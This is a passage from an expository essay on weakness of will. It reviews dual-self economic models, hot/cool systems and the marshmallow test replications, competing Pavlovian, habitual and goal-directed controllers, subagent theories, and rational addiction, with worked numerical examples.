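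Imhoff and Schmidt also asked about non-sexual acts that people avoid because of what others would think, and the erotic stories did not affect those answers. If arousal gave control to a general hot system, it should have weakened restraint of every kind. They conclude that arousal more plausibly strengthens one appetite. Ariely and Loewenstein reported in a footnote that aroused men were more short-sighted and took more risks over money, but Imhoff and Schmidt suspect that this was because the aroused men had a more taxing task. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made people less willing to wait for money by making future delays seem longer. A single valuing system with a distorted sense of time would show the same impatience.

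### Hot and cool systems in the marshmallow test

The psychologists Metcalfe and Mischel proposed in *A hot/cool-system analysis of delay of gratification* (1999) that people actually have two systems. The cool "know" system is slow, flexible, strategic and emotionally neutral. The hot "go" system handles fears and passions, and reacts by reflex to whatever stimulus is present. Stress, a person's stage of development and how she regulates herself determine the balance between them. Metcalfe's *A Hot-Cool System Analysis of Goal-Directed Volition* (2008) explicitly connects the theory with akrasia. Its examples are people who can't keep to a diet or stop smoking even when they know they may die as a result.

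Mischel's evidence came from a long series of experiments with children at a preschool on the Stanford campus. An experimenter left each child alone with a treat, such as a marshmallow, and promised a larger reward if the child waited until the experimenter returned 15 or 20 minutes later. In some versions the treat was hidden, and in others the experimenter suggested ways of coping, such as thinking about something fun. Children with such a strategy waited longer. The hot-cool theory explains this easily, because the hot system depends on a stimulus, and thinking about something else weakens that stimulus.

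The test became famous because Mischel's team traced some of the children as teenagers and found that those who had waited longer had higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The correlations were 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for the verbal part. But these figures came from only about 35 of the 653 children who had taken part, and they held only for children who could see the treat and had been given no advice.

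Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used a much larger American cohort who had taken a seven-minute version of the test at four and a half. They concentrated on 552 children whose mothers had not finished college. Waiting time correlated with school achievement at 15, but only at 0.24. The figure fell to 0.08 when they controlled for family background, home environment and early development, and to a statistically insignificant 0.05 when they added the child's abilities and behaviour at the time of the test. Most of the remaining association came from the difference between children who lasted 20 seconds and those who didn't. After controlling for background, children who waited the full seven minutes did no better than those who gave up between 20 seconds and seven minutes.

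Sperber (2024) followed 702 members of the same cohort to age 26. Children who had waited longer stayed in education longer and had a lower body mass index, with correlations of 0.17 and −0.17, but neither link held with the full set of controls. Waiting time did not reliably predict earnings, debt, depression, drug use or trouble with the police, even without controls. Sperber also reports that a team led by Daniel Benjamin traced Mischel's own subjects at about 40 and found no detectable effect on their education and careers. Those subjects were far from typical, and their average net worth was $1.8 million.

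Some researchers think these conclusions are too pessimistic. Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?* covers a reply to Watts by Armin Falk and Fabian Kosse, who stress that children who waited still did significantly better on a test of attainment ten years later. Part of the disagreement is about what to control for. If early cognitive ability helps a child wait, controlling for it removes some of the effect that interested Mischel. Broader ratings of childhood self-control, which draw on many kinds of behaviour over several years, predict health, wealth and crime in adulthood even after controlling for intelligence and social class, so a single marshmallow test may just be a poor measure of self-control.

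The follow-ups are weak evidence for or against two systems, because they test whether waiting reflects a lasting trait, which a person could have with either one system or two. The experiments in which changing what children thought about changed how long they waited are more relevant, but a single system could also explain those results if its estimate of the treat's value depends on what the child is attending to.

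### Planners, doers and cues

In 1981, before most of this work, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the consumer into a planner, who cares about utility over a whole lifetime, and a doer, who cares only about the present period. They wanted to explain why so many people use savings schemes that tie up their own money, according to *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019). The planner moves first and sets rules without any loss to itself, such as paying part of every wage into a pension. The doer then spends whatever the rules allow. Embrey notes that the main criticism of such models is that they simply stipulate a change of disposition between one decision and the next.

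In Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's 2004 model of addiction, the switch from cold to hot depends partly on chance. In each period, the cold self chooses an activity, such as going to a party or staying at home. That choice and the person's history of drug use determine how likely she is to meet a cue that puts her into a hot mode. In the hot mode she always takes the drug, while in the cold mode she takes it only if that is the best choice overall. An addict can therefore do a good deal to avoid cues, but she can't stop herself from taking the drug once a cue has triggered the hot mode.

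Bernheim and Rangel deny that their model contains two selves. They treat the hot mode as a malfunction with no preferences of its own, because addicts often say that what they did while craving was a mistake. On this view, an addict is a single maximizer who sometimes loses control of her behaviour. Embrey objects that preferences can be specific to a situation, and that someone who reliably takes a drug when she craves it has shown such a preference. On Embrey's view, the addict is a coalition, because she ranks the same outcomes differently depending on which mode she is in.

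### A long-run self and many short-run selves

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, give the cold side some power at the moment of temptation. One patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and ignores everything after it. Both kinds of self get the same enjoyment from what happens now. In each period, the long-run self can first change what the short-run self wants, at a cost to both of them, and the short-run self then acts. In the simplest version the cost is

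C = g × (T − u)

where T is the most immediate utility on offer, u is the immediate utility of the act that the long-run self wants, and g measures how hard restraint is.

Suppose that eating a slice of cake gives a woman a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 12 later, while refusing it gives her nothing now or later. If her long-run self does not interfere, she eats the cake and ends up with 10 − 12, or −2. If she refuses it, she forgoes 10 now, and the effort of restraint reduces her payoff by 10g. When g is 0.1, refusing is worth −1, so she abstains. When g is 0.3, refusing is worth −3, so she eats. She switches from abstaining to eating as g passes 0.2, with no change in her tastes or her view of the future.

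Even when she abstains, being offered the cake leaves her worse off, so she would give up as much as 1 to have it taken away before she saw it. When restraint is harder, she would give up as much as 2. The model also produces preference reversal without a hyperbolic curve. If she has to decide today whether to have cake tomorrow, today's short-run self has nothing to gain, so it does not need restraining. She compares 0 with −2 and declines. Tomorrow, with the cake in front of her and g at 0.3, she eats it.

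The most direct evidence for a cost of restraint comes from a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin. Subjects memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room, where they had to report the number. Among those who saw the real desserts, 63 per cent of people remembering seven digits chose the cake, against 41 per cent of those remembering two. Among those who saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent. Fudenberg and Levine identify the long-run self with the mental resources that the digits occupy. If restraint draws on the same resources, remembering a longer number raises the cost of restraint, much as raising g from 0.1 to 0.3 would, and more people choose the cake.

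But if remembering digits makes restraint harder, resisting a strong temptation should also make it harder. Fudenberg and Levine therefore prefer a convex cost, which rises faster than the pleasure forgone. They connect this with the disputed idea that self-control is a limited resource. Suppose that the cost is 0.03 times the square of the pleasure the woman forgoes, and that someone offers her half a slice of cake, which brings 5 units of pleasure now and 6 of harm later. Her loss is 0.75 if she refuses and 1 if she eats, so she refuses. If a whole slice is on the table as well, her loss is 3 if she refuses both, 2 if she eats the whole slice and 1.75 if she eats the half, so she takes the half. Adding the whole slice, which she doesn't choose, has changed her choice between the other two options. This can't happen if a fixed utility function ranks the desserts themselves.

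The model also explains a puzzle about risk. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that, on the standard theory, anyone who refused this bet at every level of wealth below $350,000 would also, with wealth of $340,000, refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet. In Fudenberg and Levine's explanation, people decide how much to save at the bank, where nothing tempts them, and take out only as much cash as they mean to spend. Someone with $300 in her pocket would spend a small win the same evening, so she judges the small bet against the $300, but she would save most of a large win, so she judges the large bet against her lifetime wealth. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the beta-delta model makes the same prediction.

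The two models make different predictions for O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the report and the four films. The sophisticated beta-delta chooser writes the report on the second Saturday. Fudenberg and Levine's chooser has the same long-run self every week, so she doesn't need to anticipate what a different planner will do later. She writes the report at the first opportunity or never, which some readers have called unrealistic. Fudenberg and Levine answer that in real life the burden of a task varies unpredictably from week to week, which would produce intermediate delays in their model too, and that they know of no experiment that settles the question.

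### How the models differ

Embrey's review covers many more models, including two that change the relation between the parts. In one by Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, an affective system favours the most gratifying option, and a deliberative system can move behaviour away from that option by exerting willpower. In one by Tom Cunningham, the two systems have the same goal but different information, so their conflict is a failure of communication.

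| Model | What the parts want | Who moves first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Shefrin | Planner: lifetime utility. Doer: utility now | Planner, by setting rules | Doer spends within the rules |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Cold self: the best life overall. Hot mode: the drug | Cold self, by choosing a way of life | A cue may trigger the hot mode |
| Fudenberg and Levine | The same things now, but only the long-run self counts the future | Long-run self, by paying to alter the short-run self's wants | Short-run self acts |
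| Loewenstein and O'Donoghue | Affective system: gratification. Deliberative system: long-term good, less the cost of willpower | Affective system, whose favourite act is the default | Deliberative system overrides it if that is worth the effort |
| Cunningham | The same thing | System 1, by forming a judgement | System 2 acts, taking the judgement into account |

The models also have different implications for whether a person who gives in is akratic. Levy's test is whether an incentive would have changed what she did. No incentive would change what Bernheim and Rangel's addict does once she is in the hot mode, so her act is closer to compulsion. An incentive could change what Fudenberg and Levine's cake eater does, because with g at 0.3, a later payment worth more than 1 would make refusing the better choice. But she isn't strictly akratic either, because eating is the better option for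 her once the effort of refusing is counted. Her belief that she ought to refuse is true only if it leaves that effort out. Neither model fits well with Loewenstein's original observation that people act against their interest in full knowledge that they are doing so.

### Two systems, or two states of one

Fudenberg and Levine say that their model could also describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. Embrey reports that Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's model makes the same choices as some single-self model, and so does every model of the first three kinds in the table that has a rational planner or long-run self. In one such single-self model, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer derived a cost of temptation with the same form as the linear cost above.

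Choices alone therefore can't show that a person has two selves. Interpreting choices that way still affects how people judge one another. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue suggest that the rich, who seldom have to restrain their desires, are likely to judge the short-sighted behaviour of the poor too harshly.

Critics of two-system theories, such as Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul in 2009, object that the features assigned to each system don't reliably occur together. Revenge, Ainslie's example, is hot but takes patience and planning. A habit such as silencing an alarm is automatic but involves little emotion. If such mixtures are common, "hot" and "cool" are the ends of several separate scales, and a theorist who lists ten features of each system is describing stereotypes rather than two distinct systems.

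Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich replied in 2013 that only one difference between the two kinds of process is essential. One kind needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and the other runs without it. Speed, emotion and other features are typical of one kind or the other, but exceptions don't refute the theory. They also think that the fast process normally supplies a default response and the slow one may then intervene. Embrey takes this as evidence against models like Fudenberg and Levine's, which need both processes to run in parallel.

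The arousal experiments are weak evidence for two systems as Evans and Stanovich define them. Ariely and Loewenstein's students had time to consider each question, so they presumably used slower thinking both when aroused and when not, and it gave different answers. That looks like one evaluator whose weights change with its state, just as a maximizer wants food more when hungry. People also forecast these changes badly (the empathy gap), but a single self with a poor memory for hunger would make the same mistake.

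The dessert experiment is better evidence, because the digits occupied working memory and made a clear difference only when the real cake was there. But a single evaluator might also need working memory to bring the later harms of eating cake to mind, and it would then choose cake more often when busy. If people with seven digits in mind still judged the fruit salad better as they picked up the ticket for cake, their judgement didn't control their choice, as two-system theories predict. If the digits stopped them from making that judgement, one distracted evaluator is enough to explain the result.

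## Several controllers competing for one body

Psychologists who study animal learning divide the mind into controllers, which are mechanisms that differ in what they store and how they turn it into action. Most of these psychologists recognise three controllers. This division is easier to test than the one between hot and cold systems, because controllers that store different things should make different mistakes when circumstances change.

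### Three ways of choosing an action

The Pavlovian controller is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at a signal that food was coming. It learns which events predict something good or bad, but its responses are innate. Animals approach signs of reward and freeze or withdraw in response to signs of harm.

The habitual controller stores one number for each action in each situation, which estimates how well things go after that action. Each time the animal acts, the number moves part of the way towards the latest result. If pressing a lever has a stored value of 0.6 and a press earns a reward of 1, a controller that corrects a tenth of the error raises the value to 0.64. The controller favours the action with the highest number. Dayan and Berridge (2014) call these values "free-floating", because they can become detached from any specific outcome. The controller is fast because it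 only compares stored numbers, but those numbers can be out of date.

The goal-directed controller uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes. It searches the tree of possible consequences, values the outcomes according to present needs and selects the best branch. It can respond at once to a change in the world, but the search is slow and becomes error-prone when the tree is large.

When the alarm rings at six, all three may be active in the woman with the thesis. The noise is unpleasant and the bed is warm, which favours withdrawing under the covers. Pressing the button has ended the noise hundreds of times, so that action has a high stored value. She can also look ahead and see that getting up leads to a finished chapter. Theories based on stored values alone explain much of how the brain's dopamine cells respond to reward, but Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values,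 and the Basal Ganglia*, consider them an incomplete account of how the brain controls action.

### When innate responses defeat learned interest

In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a small key shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds did not have to do anything to get it, but 68 of the 70 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026). A year later, Williams and Williams changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Most of their pigeons kept pecking, though less often, and lost a good deal of food.

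Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether pigeons keep pecking because they have not learned that pecking makes them lose food. They gave each bird two kinds of trial. A peck at a red key cancelled the grain, while a peck at a white key made no difference, and the experimenters matched how often grain came on both kinds. The pigeons were sensitive to the rule about the red key, but they did not stop pecking it.

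Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a model of this conflict. Their pigeon learns the average amount of food per trial (V), the value of holding back (Qhold) and the value of pecking (Qpeck). A weight between 0 and 1, written ω, sets how much the innate response counts. The strengths of the two tendencies are

holding back = (1 − ω)(Qhold − V)

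pecking = (1 − ω)(Qpeck − V) + ωV

Suppose the pigeon currently gets food on half the trials and has learned that holding back always brings one unit of food and pecking brings none. With ω at 0.2, holding back scores 0.4 and pecking scores −0.3. With ω at 0.8, holding back scores 0.1 and pecking scores 0.3, so pecking scores higher even though it has never brought food. In the simulations, the pigeon with the low weight ended up holding back on nearly every trial, and the one with the high weight on only about 40 per cent. The model also explains why restraint is hard to perfect. Holding back more often brings the pigeon more food, which raises V and strengthens the urge to peck.

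Both controllers in this model assign the same value to food, but the learned controller can adopt any action that brings reward, while the Pavlovian one is mostly limited to approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues contrast this with Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's model, in which the affective system has only short-term goals. In their view, a person can look short-sighted even if no part of her discounts the future steeply, because innate responses are directed at whatever is within reach. They don't explain all hyperbolic discounting this way, since it also appears in purely cognitive tasks that offer nothing to approach.

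Sanabria and colleagues found much less pecking in a similar experiment. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the two studies may have used different kinds of bird. Some rats go to the signal for food while others go to where the food will arrive, and pigeons may vary in the same way. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results by giving the innate component a high weight in one simulation and a low weight in the other. But they set the weights by hand, and the experiments also differed in procedure, so this shows only that differences between birds could explain the discrepancy. Lesaint and colleagues also report that pigeons that could not stop pecking would shift to a second, harmless key if they had one.

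Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they drove it away by running towards it and could reach it only by walking the other way. Over ten days, these chicks reached the cup within a minute on 22 per cent of trials when their whole surroundings moved with it, and on 35 per cent when only the cup moved. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, and they succeeded on 94 and 99 per cent of trials in the same two conditions.

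One chick in the difficult condition got around the problem by not looking at the food. It held its head high, sidestepped along the wall until it faced a piece of glitter tape above the cup, and only then lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Similarly, children waited longer for a marshmallow when it was hidden.

Hershberger did not think two controllers were in conflict. In his view, an animal selects what it wants to see, such as a cup getting larger, and its muscles automatically reduce the difference between that and what it actually sees. When the cup moves twice as far as the chick, each correction increases the error. A single controller working in reverse would explain the failures, so the chicks are weaker evidence for competition than the pigeons.

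Dayan and colleagues extend their account to everyday temptation with a simulated maze. An agent heads for food behind a fence while a light that it associates with food shines elsewhere. With a low ω it gets to the food, and with a high ω it goes to the light from almost anywhere in the maze. At intermediate values, the result depends on where it starts. They suggest that someone on her way to work might similarly turn aside for a cream bun, or choose a route that takes her past the bakery. Wolfgang Köhler had seen something similar in dogs. When he released them far from a fence with food behind it, they ran round the fence, but when he released them close to it, they ran straight towards the food and failed to reach it.

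### Holding back for a reward

In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012), Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues looked for the same bias in 47 adults. Participants saw one of four abstract pictures at a time and had to learn by trial and error whether to press a button or hold back. For two of the pictures the right response usually won £1, and for the other two it usually avoided losing £1. Participants found it easier to learn to press when they could win money, and easier to learn to hold back when they could lose it. Only 26 of the 47 met the researchers' standard for learning the right response to all four pictures.

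A model that learned only from the consequences of each response didn't reproduce this pattern, even when it included random errors and a general tendency to press. The best model added a Pavlovian term, which made pressing more likely when a picture predicted winning and less likely when it predicted losing. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020) reports a similar pattern in 75 people. Brain scans gave less support for a separate controller, since Guitart-Masip and colleagues found no region whose activity could explain the Pavlovian effect.

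Someone who never learns that she should hold back isn't akratic when she presses, because she doesn't judge that holding back would be better. Errors people make after learning the rule come closer to akrasia, but their choices alone can't show what they thought was right.

The strength of the bias also seems to depend on circumstances. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (2019) relates it to how much control people have over what happens to them. This would make sense if, as Dayan and colleagues suggest, ω reflected how useful innate responses had been, because a person who cannot affect the outcome loses nothing by following an innate response.

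### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking (the pleasure a reward gives) from wanting (the motivation to get it). With Terry Robinson, he studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. These rats would starve with food in front of them unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, as other rats do. Conversely, drugs that raise dopamine can make rats work harder for sugar without increasing these signs of pleasure. Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but the two results suggest that different mechanisms produce wanting and liking.

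Wanting can also change before an animal has any new experience to learn from. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge trained rats to associate the appearance of a lever with a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. After the experimenters used drugs to induce a strong salt appetite, the rats approached the lever the next time it appeared, although they had never tasted the salt as pleasant. A value stored from experience would still have been negative. The Pavlovian controller can therefore respond to a new bodily need, which makes its boundary with the goal-directed controller less clear than the list of three suggests.

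Berridge's distinction would help explain why an addict may crave a drug that she no longer enjoys much. It also raises a difficulty for Ainslie, who holds that only expected rewards motivate people. If a cue can make someone want a drug more than she expects to enjoy it, Ainslie has to count whatever makes her choose the drug as a reward, whether or not it brings her pleasure.

### Whether people have habits

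Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine used the devaluation test for habits on rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for a reward, then made the reward repellent by pairing it with something noxious. As Haas (2018) explains in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while rats with longer training kept pressing. Experimenters withhold the reward during such a test, so a rat can't learn from the test itself that the reward is now repellent. The rats that stopped must have used what they already knew about the outcome.

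Rats seem to keep a plan for reaching a goal even after their behavior becomes habitual. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross inactivated part of the frontal cortex in rats whose long training had made their behavior habitual, and the rats became goal-directed again. This is some of the best evidence that two controllers exist side by side, because if practice had changed a single controller, the rats would have had no plan to return to.

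Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. In The Brains Blog roundtable, Moors cites a series of five failed attempts published in 2018. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, but did not detect habits either. The usual test can also produce results that look like habit when there is none. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experimenter does not devalue the outcome enough, people may keep responding because they still want it.

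Time pressure might expose a habit by leaving too little time for planning. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared the devaluation test with one that changes the correct response to a familiar cue, and the two tests gave different results. Someone who gives the old response in a hurry may only need more time to retrieve the new one, so errors on the two tests may not mean the same thing.

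*Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) presents evidence for separate systems. Studies have found reduced goal-directed control in obsessive-compulsive disorder, alcohol use disorder, binge eating and gambling disorder, often in proportion to the disorder's severity. But people may plan less well without having stronger habits. The case for two learned controllers is much better in rats than in people, whose everyday habits are probably older and stronger than any habit an experimenter can train.

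### How one action wins

If several controllers are active at once, the brain needs a way to prevent them from moving the body in different directions. Peter Redgrave and colleagues think the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, do this. In their model, which Sotala (2019) describes in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against particular actions. The basal ganglia normally inhibit the routes to movement, and a successful bid lifts the inhibition on one route. Signals that loop back from the basal ganglia also weaken the systems behind the losing bids, so a small lead can become decisive. For example, a hungry diner keeps eating while her hunger suppresses weak signs of danger, but if the curtains catch fire, the bid to run becomes strong enough to reverse the inhibition.

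This model explains how one action wins but not how strong each bid should be or whether the bids share a scale of value. In the pigeon model, innate and learned tendencies add together. For habits and plans, Dayan and colleagues propose favouring the more reliable controller, which is the rule Haas's arbiter follows. The goal-directed controller has the advantage early in training because it makes better use of a few experiences. With practice, the habitual controller's stored values improve, and it takes over.

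Redgrave and colleagues list long practice, predictable tasks and stress among the conditions that favour habits. An experienced driver can steer by habit while talking, but returns to goal-directed control if someone steps into the road. If an arbiter switches control in this way, a person would be made up of separate control systems that work together.

### Two explanations of akrasia

Haas bases her explanation of akrasia on the reliability rule. She assumes that a person's judgement about what is best comes from the goal-directed controller, so akrasia occurs when another controller determines the action. Davidson's man gets out of bed to brush his teeth because brushing them has worked well on thousands of nights. The goal-directed controller registers that he is comfortable tonight and rates staying in bed higher. But in such a familiar situation the habitual controller counts as more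 reliable, so it determines what he does. Haas expects this kind of akrasia to correct itself if it recurs, because the habitual controller will learn from the bad results.

Haas explains Austin's second helping of ice cream differently. As he begins to think through his options, the attraction of the ice cream triggers a Pavlovian response that removes the branch on which he refuses it. He can still foresee the bad consequences of eating, but he is no longer comparing eating with refusing, which is why he can eat so calmly. The experiment behind this idea found that people cut off branches containing a large loss, so applying it to a large pleasure extends the finding. If refusal has dropped out of the comparison, it is also unclear whether Austin still judges that he should refuse. Haas answers that the options a person is conscious of may differ from those her decision systems are processing.

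Haas also applies the theory to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Many who continued sweated and laughed at odd moments, which suggests that they did not endorse what they were doing.

Ward objects that Haas's account covers too much. Someone who sets out for a friend's party but drives to work out of habit acts against her plan, yet she is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. Haas could add that the akratic person must be aware of her better judgement as she acts, but would then need to explain that awareness. Ward also points out that people often keep their resolutions by deliberating less, which is surprising if akrasia results from too little goal-directed control. A would-be vegetarian, for example, does better to look only at the vegetarian dishes than to weigh up the whole menu.

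Moors explains most akrasia without a habitual controller. She argues that goal-directed processes can be as automatic as habits and are better at securing good results, so they should normally prevail when the two conflict. In her example, a smoker is torn between protecting her health and relieving stress. The smoker may light up even if she values her health more, because one cigarette is almost certain to bring some relief now, whereas refusing one makes only a small and uncertain difference to whether she gets cancer. She may also never have considered other ways to relieve her stress. Moors concludes that some apparently weak-willed behaviour is really strong-willed, because a more valuable or more achievable goal is driving it.

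This fits the poor record of attempts to train habits in people, but it lets Moors explain any action that survives devaluation by proposing a further goal. Her account is testable only if an experimenter satisfies that goal in another way. Moors predicts that the smoker will smoke less if her stress has already been relieved, whereas a habit should continue as long as the cues are the same. Even if Moors is right, she still has to explain why the smoker sincerely judges that she ought to stop.

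### From controllers to subagents

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought the parts of the mind could exploit one another. In *The Society of Mind*, he describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry enough to stay awake, although he knew Challenger had no interest in the problem. In Minsky's description, an agency for Work used Anger to stop Sleep. He suggests that Work has to act indirectly because an animal that could simply switch off sleep, hunger or pain would soon die.

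Sotala develops this picture with ideas from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. He describes "protectors", subagents that block whatever led to disaster in the past and whose bids have extra weight. In his invented example, Eric learns as a child that disagreeing with people is dangerous, so a protector makes him always say yes. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask him for things. When that fails, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse.

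Sotala also treats a habit as a subagent. If a woman checks her phone whenever she is bored, the subagent is the neural pattern that responds to boredom with an intention to look at the phone. She thinks she would do better to let her mind wander, but this thought does not override other subsystems, which have learned from long experience that the phone is interesting. Sotala concludes that "akrasia is subagent disagreement about what to do". On his view, the system as a whole still favours the phone, so the woman has not failed to act on something she knows as a whole.

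Disagreement among subagents can't be the whole explanation, since someone who feels torn and then does what she thinks best is not akratic. Sotala needs to add that in akrasia, the subagents behind the person's considered judgement lose. He also says that the weighted bids amount to an implicit calculation of expected utility. If the weights were constant, the woman would be a maximizer rather than a coalition.

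A further objection is that calling a habit an agent adds nothing. "Boredom has become associated with looking at the phone" predicts the same behaviour as "a subagent wants her to look at the phone". Sotala describes talk of subagents as a drastic simplification. The devaluation test strengthens the objection, because it identifies a habit as behaviour that continues after its outcome has become worthless. An agent with a goal would stop at that point, and would find another way to reach the goal if someone blocked the first.

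By that standard, Minsky's Work has a better claim to be an agent, because it found an indirect method when it had no direct one. But a single planner who knew that anger would keep him awake could have used the same trick. The case for Eric's protectors would be stronger if clinicians could show that blocking one symptom reliably produced another that served the same purpose, and that the new symptom disappeared once it was safe for him to refuse people.

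## One self with costs, uncertainty and changing judgements

Minsky's trick with anger needs only one planner. Some economists, psychologists and philosophers likewise explain much of inner conflict in terms of a single person who finds it hard to resist temptation, guesses at an uncertain future or changes her mind. If that is enough to explain what people do, feeling torn is poor evidence that a person has parts with separate values.

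### The value of a menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go somewhere that serves both and resist. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore give her preferences over menus as well as over dishes. The value of a menu is

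U = max[u + v] − max v

where u ranks the dishes as she would if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. She orders the dish with the highest u + v. The second term subtracts the pull of the most tempting dish on the menu. If she orders that dish, the two v's cancel and resisting costs her nothing. If she orders another, she pays the difference between their v's.

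Suppose a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 4 and a v of 5. A menu with only the salad is worth 10. When both are on offer, the salad's total is 10 and the burger's is 9, so she orders the salad, but the menu is worth only 10 − 5, or 5. She would give up as much as 5 to have the burger taken away, even though she isn't going to eat it. If the burger's v is 8, its total rises to 12 and she orders it. The menu is then worth 12 − 8, or 4, the same as a menu with only the burger.

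This woman's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, and one fixed function describes everything she does. She is a maximizer if an outcome includes the dishes she turned down, so that eating salad when a burger was available differs from eating salad when it was the only dish. A theorist who could add anything to the description of an outcome could explain any behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer limit this freedom with an axiom called set betweenness, under which the combination of two menus is no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. The axiom would fail for someone who could resist chips or cake separately but not when both were available.

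Fudenberg and Levine's cost of restraint is a special case of this formula. Their slice of cake brings 10 now and −12 later, so u is −2 for eating and 0 for refusing. If the cake's v is 10g, where g is the difficulty of restraint, refusing is worth −10g and eating is worth −2, as in the two-self model. Fudenberg and Levine also prove, more generally, that the game between the long-run self and the short-run selves has the same solutions as a single person's decision problem with a cost of self-control.

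Bénabou and Pycia's *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* translates in the other direction, deriving Gul and Pesendorfer's menu values from a struggle between a Doer, who cares only about v, and a Planner, who cares about u + v. Each spends energy to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total energy spent. When the burger's v is 5, the Doer gains 5 if the burger wins, while the Planner gains only 1 if the salad wins. The Doer therefore spends five times as much and wins five times out of six. In the morning, the woman expects a salad worth 10 one time in six and a burger worth 4 otherwise, so the menu is worth 5.

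Gul and Pesendorfer's diner also values the menu at 5, but she always eats the salad. Someone who knew only what the woman would pay to avoid the burger could not tell which model was right. Watching her at lunch would distinguish the two models but wouldn't reveal how many selves she had, because a diner with one self whose cravings varied from day to day would also sometimes eat the burger.

Choices between uncertain rewards can test whether the cost of restraint rises faster than the pleasure forgone. Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms imply that people would choose between cake and fruit in the same way if each dessert had only a one-in-ten chance of arriving. If the cost does rise faster, as Fudenberg and Levine suspect, more people should choose fruit, because a small chance of cake is disproportionately easy to give up. A single self could also produce that result. A cost that rises in this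 way can lead a dieter to welcome frozen yogurt as a compromise between broccoli and ice cream, like the half slice of cake in Fudenberg and Levine's model. Uncertainty about how strong the temptation will be can also explain the dieter's preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) consider this in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, which asks how a person who faces temptation but is otherwise rational might behave.

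### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) model addiction without temptation. Their addict has consistent preferences and plans her consumption with its later effects in mind. *Addiction*, which discusses this family of theories, describes each act of consumption as both immediate enjoyment and an investment. Past smoking builds up a stock that gradually wears off. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more valuable to her, so smoking today gives her a reason to smoke tomorrow.

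This can make her habit unstable. Suppose a smoker on exactly eight cigarettes a day has no reason to change. If a stressful month takes her to ten, her larger stock makes each cigarette worth more to her, and her best plan may be to keep increasing. If an illness had instead taken her down to six, her best plan might have been to quit. Becker and Murphy use this instability to explain why addicts binge and why people end strong addictions by stopping all at once. They also expect addicts to respond more to a permanent price change than to a temporary one.

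In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi tested whether smokers look ahead in this way. They found that smoking fell after American states passed tax rises but before the rises took effect. This is good evidence of foresight but not of consistency, since O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated person also looks ahead and still gives in.

Becker and Murphy's theory has trouble explaining why some people pay to be restrained. Their smoker always carries out her plan unless her circumstances change, so, as *Cigarette Taxes and Smoking Participation* points out, a higher tax can only make her worse off. She also would not open the kind of savings account described in *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy*, which returns a smoker's money after six months only if she passes a nicotine test. She would not need the account if she meant to quit,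 and she would lose her money if she meant to keep smoking. Some smokers open such accounts anyway. Gul and Pesendorfer can explain this with one self, because the prospect of losing the money may make the next cigarette less tempting and so reduce the effort of refusing it.

### Doubt about the future

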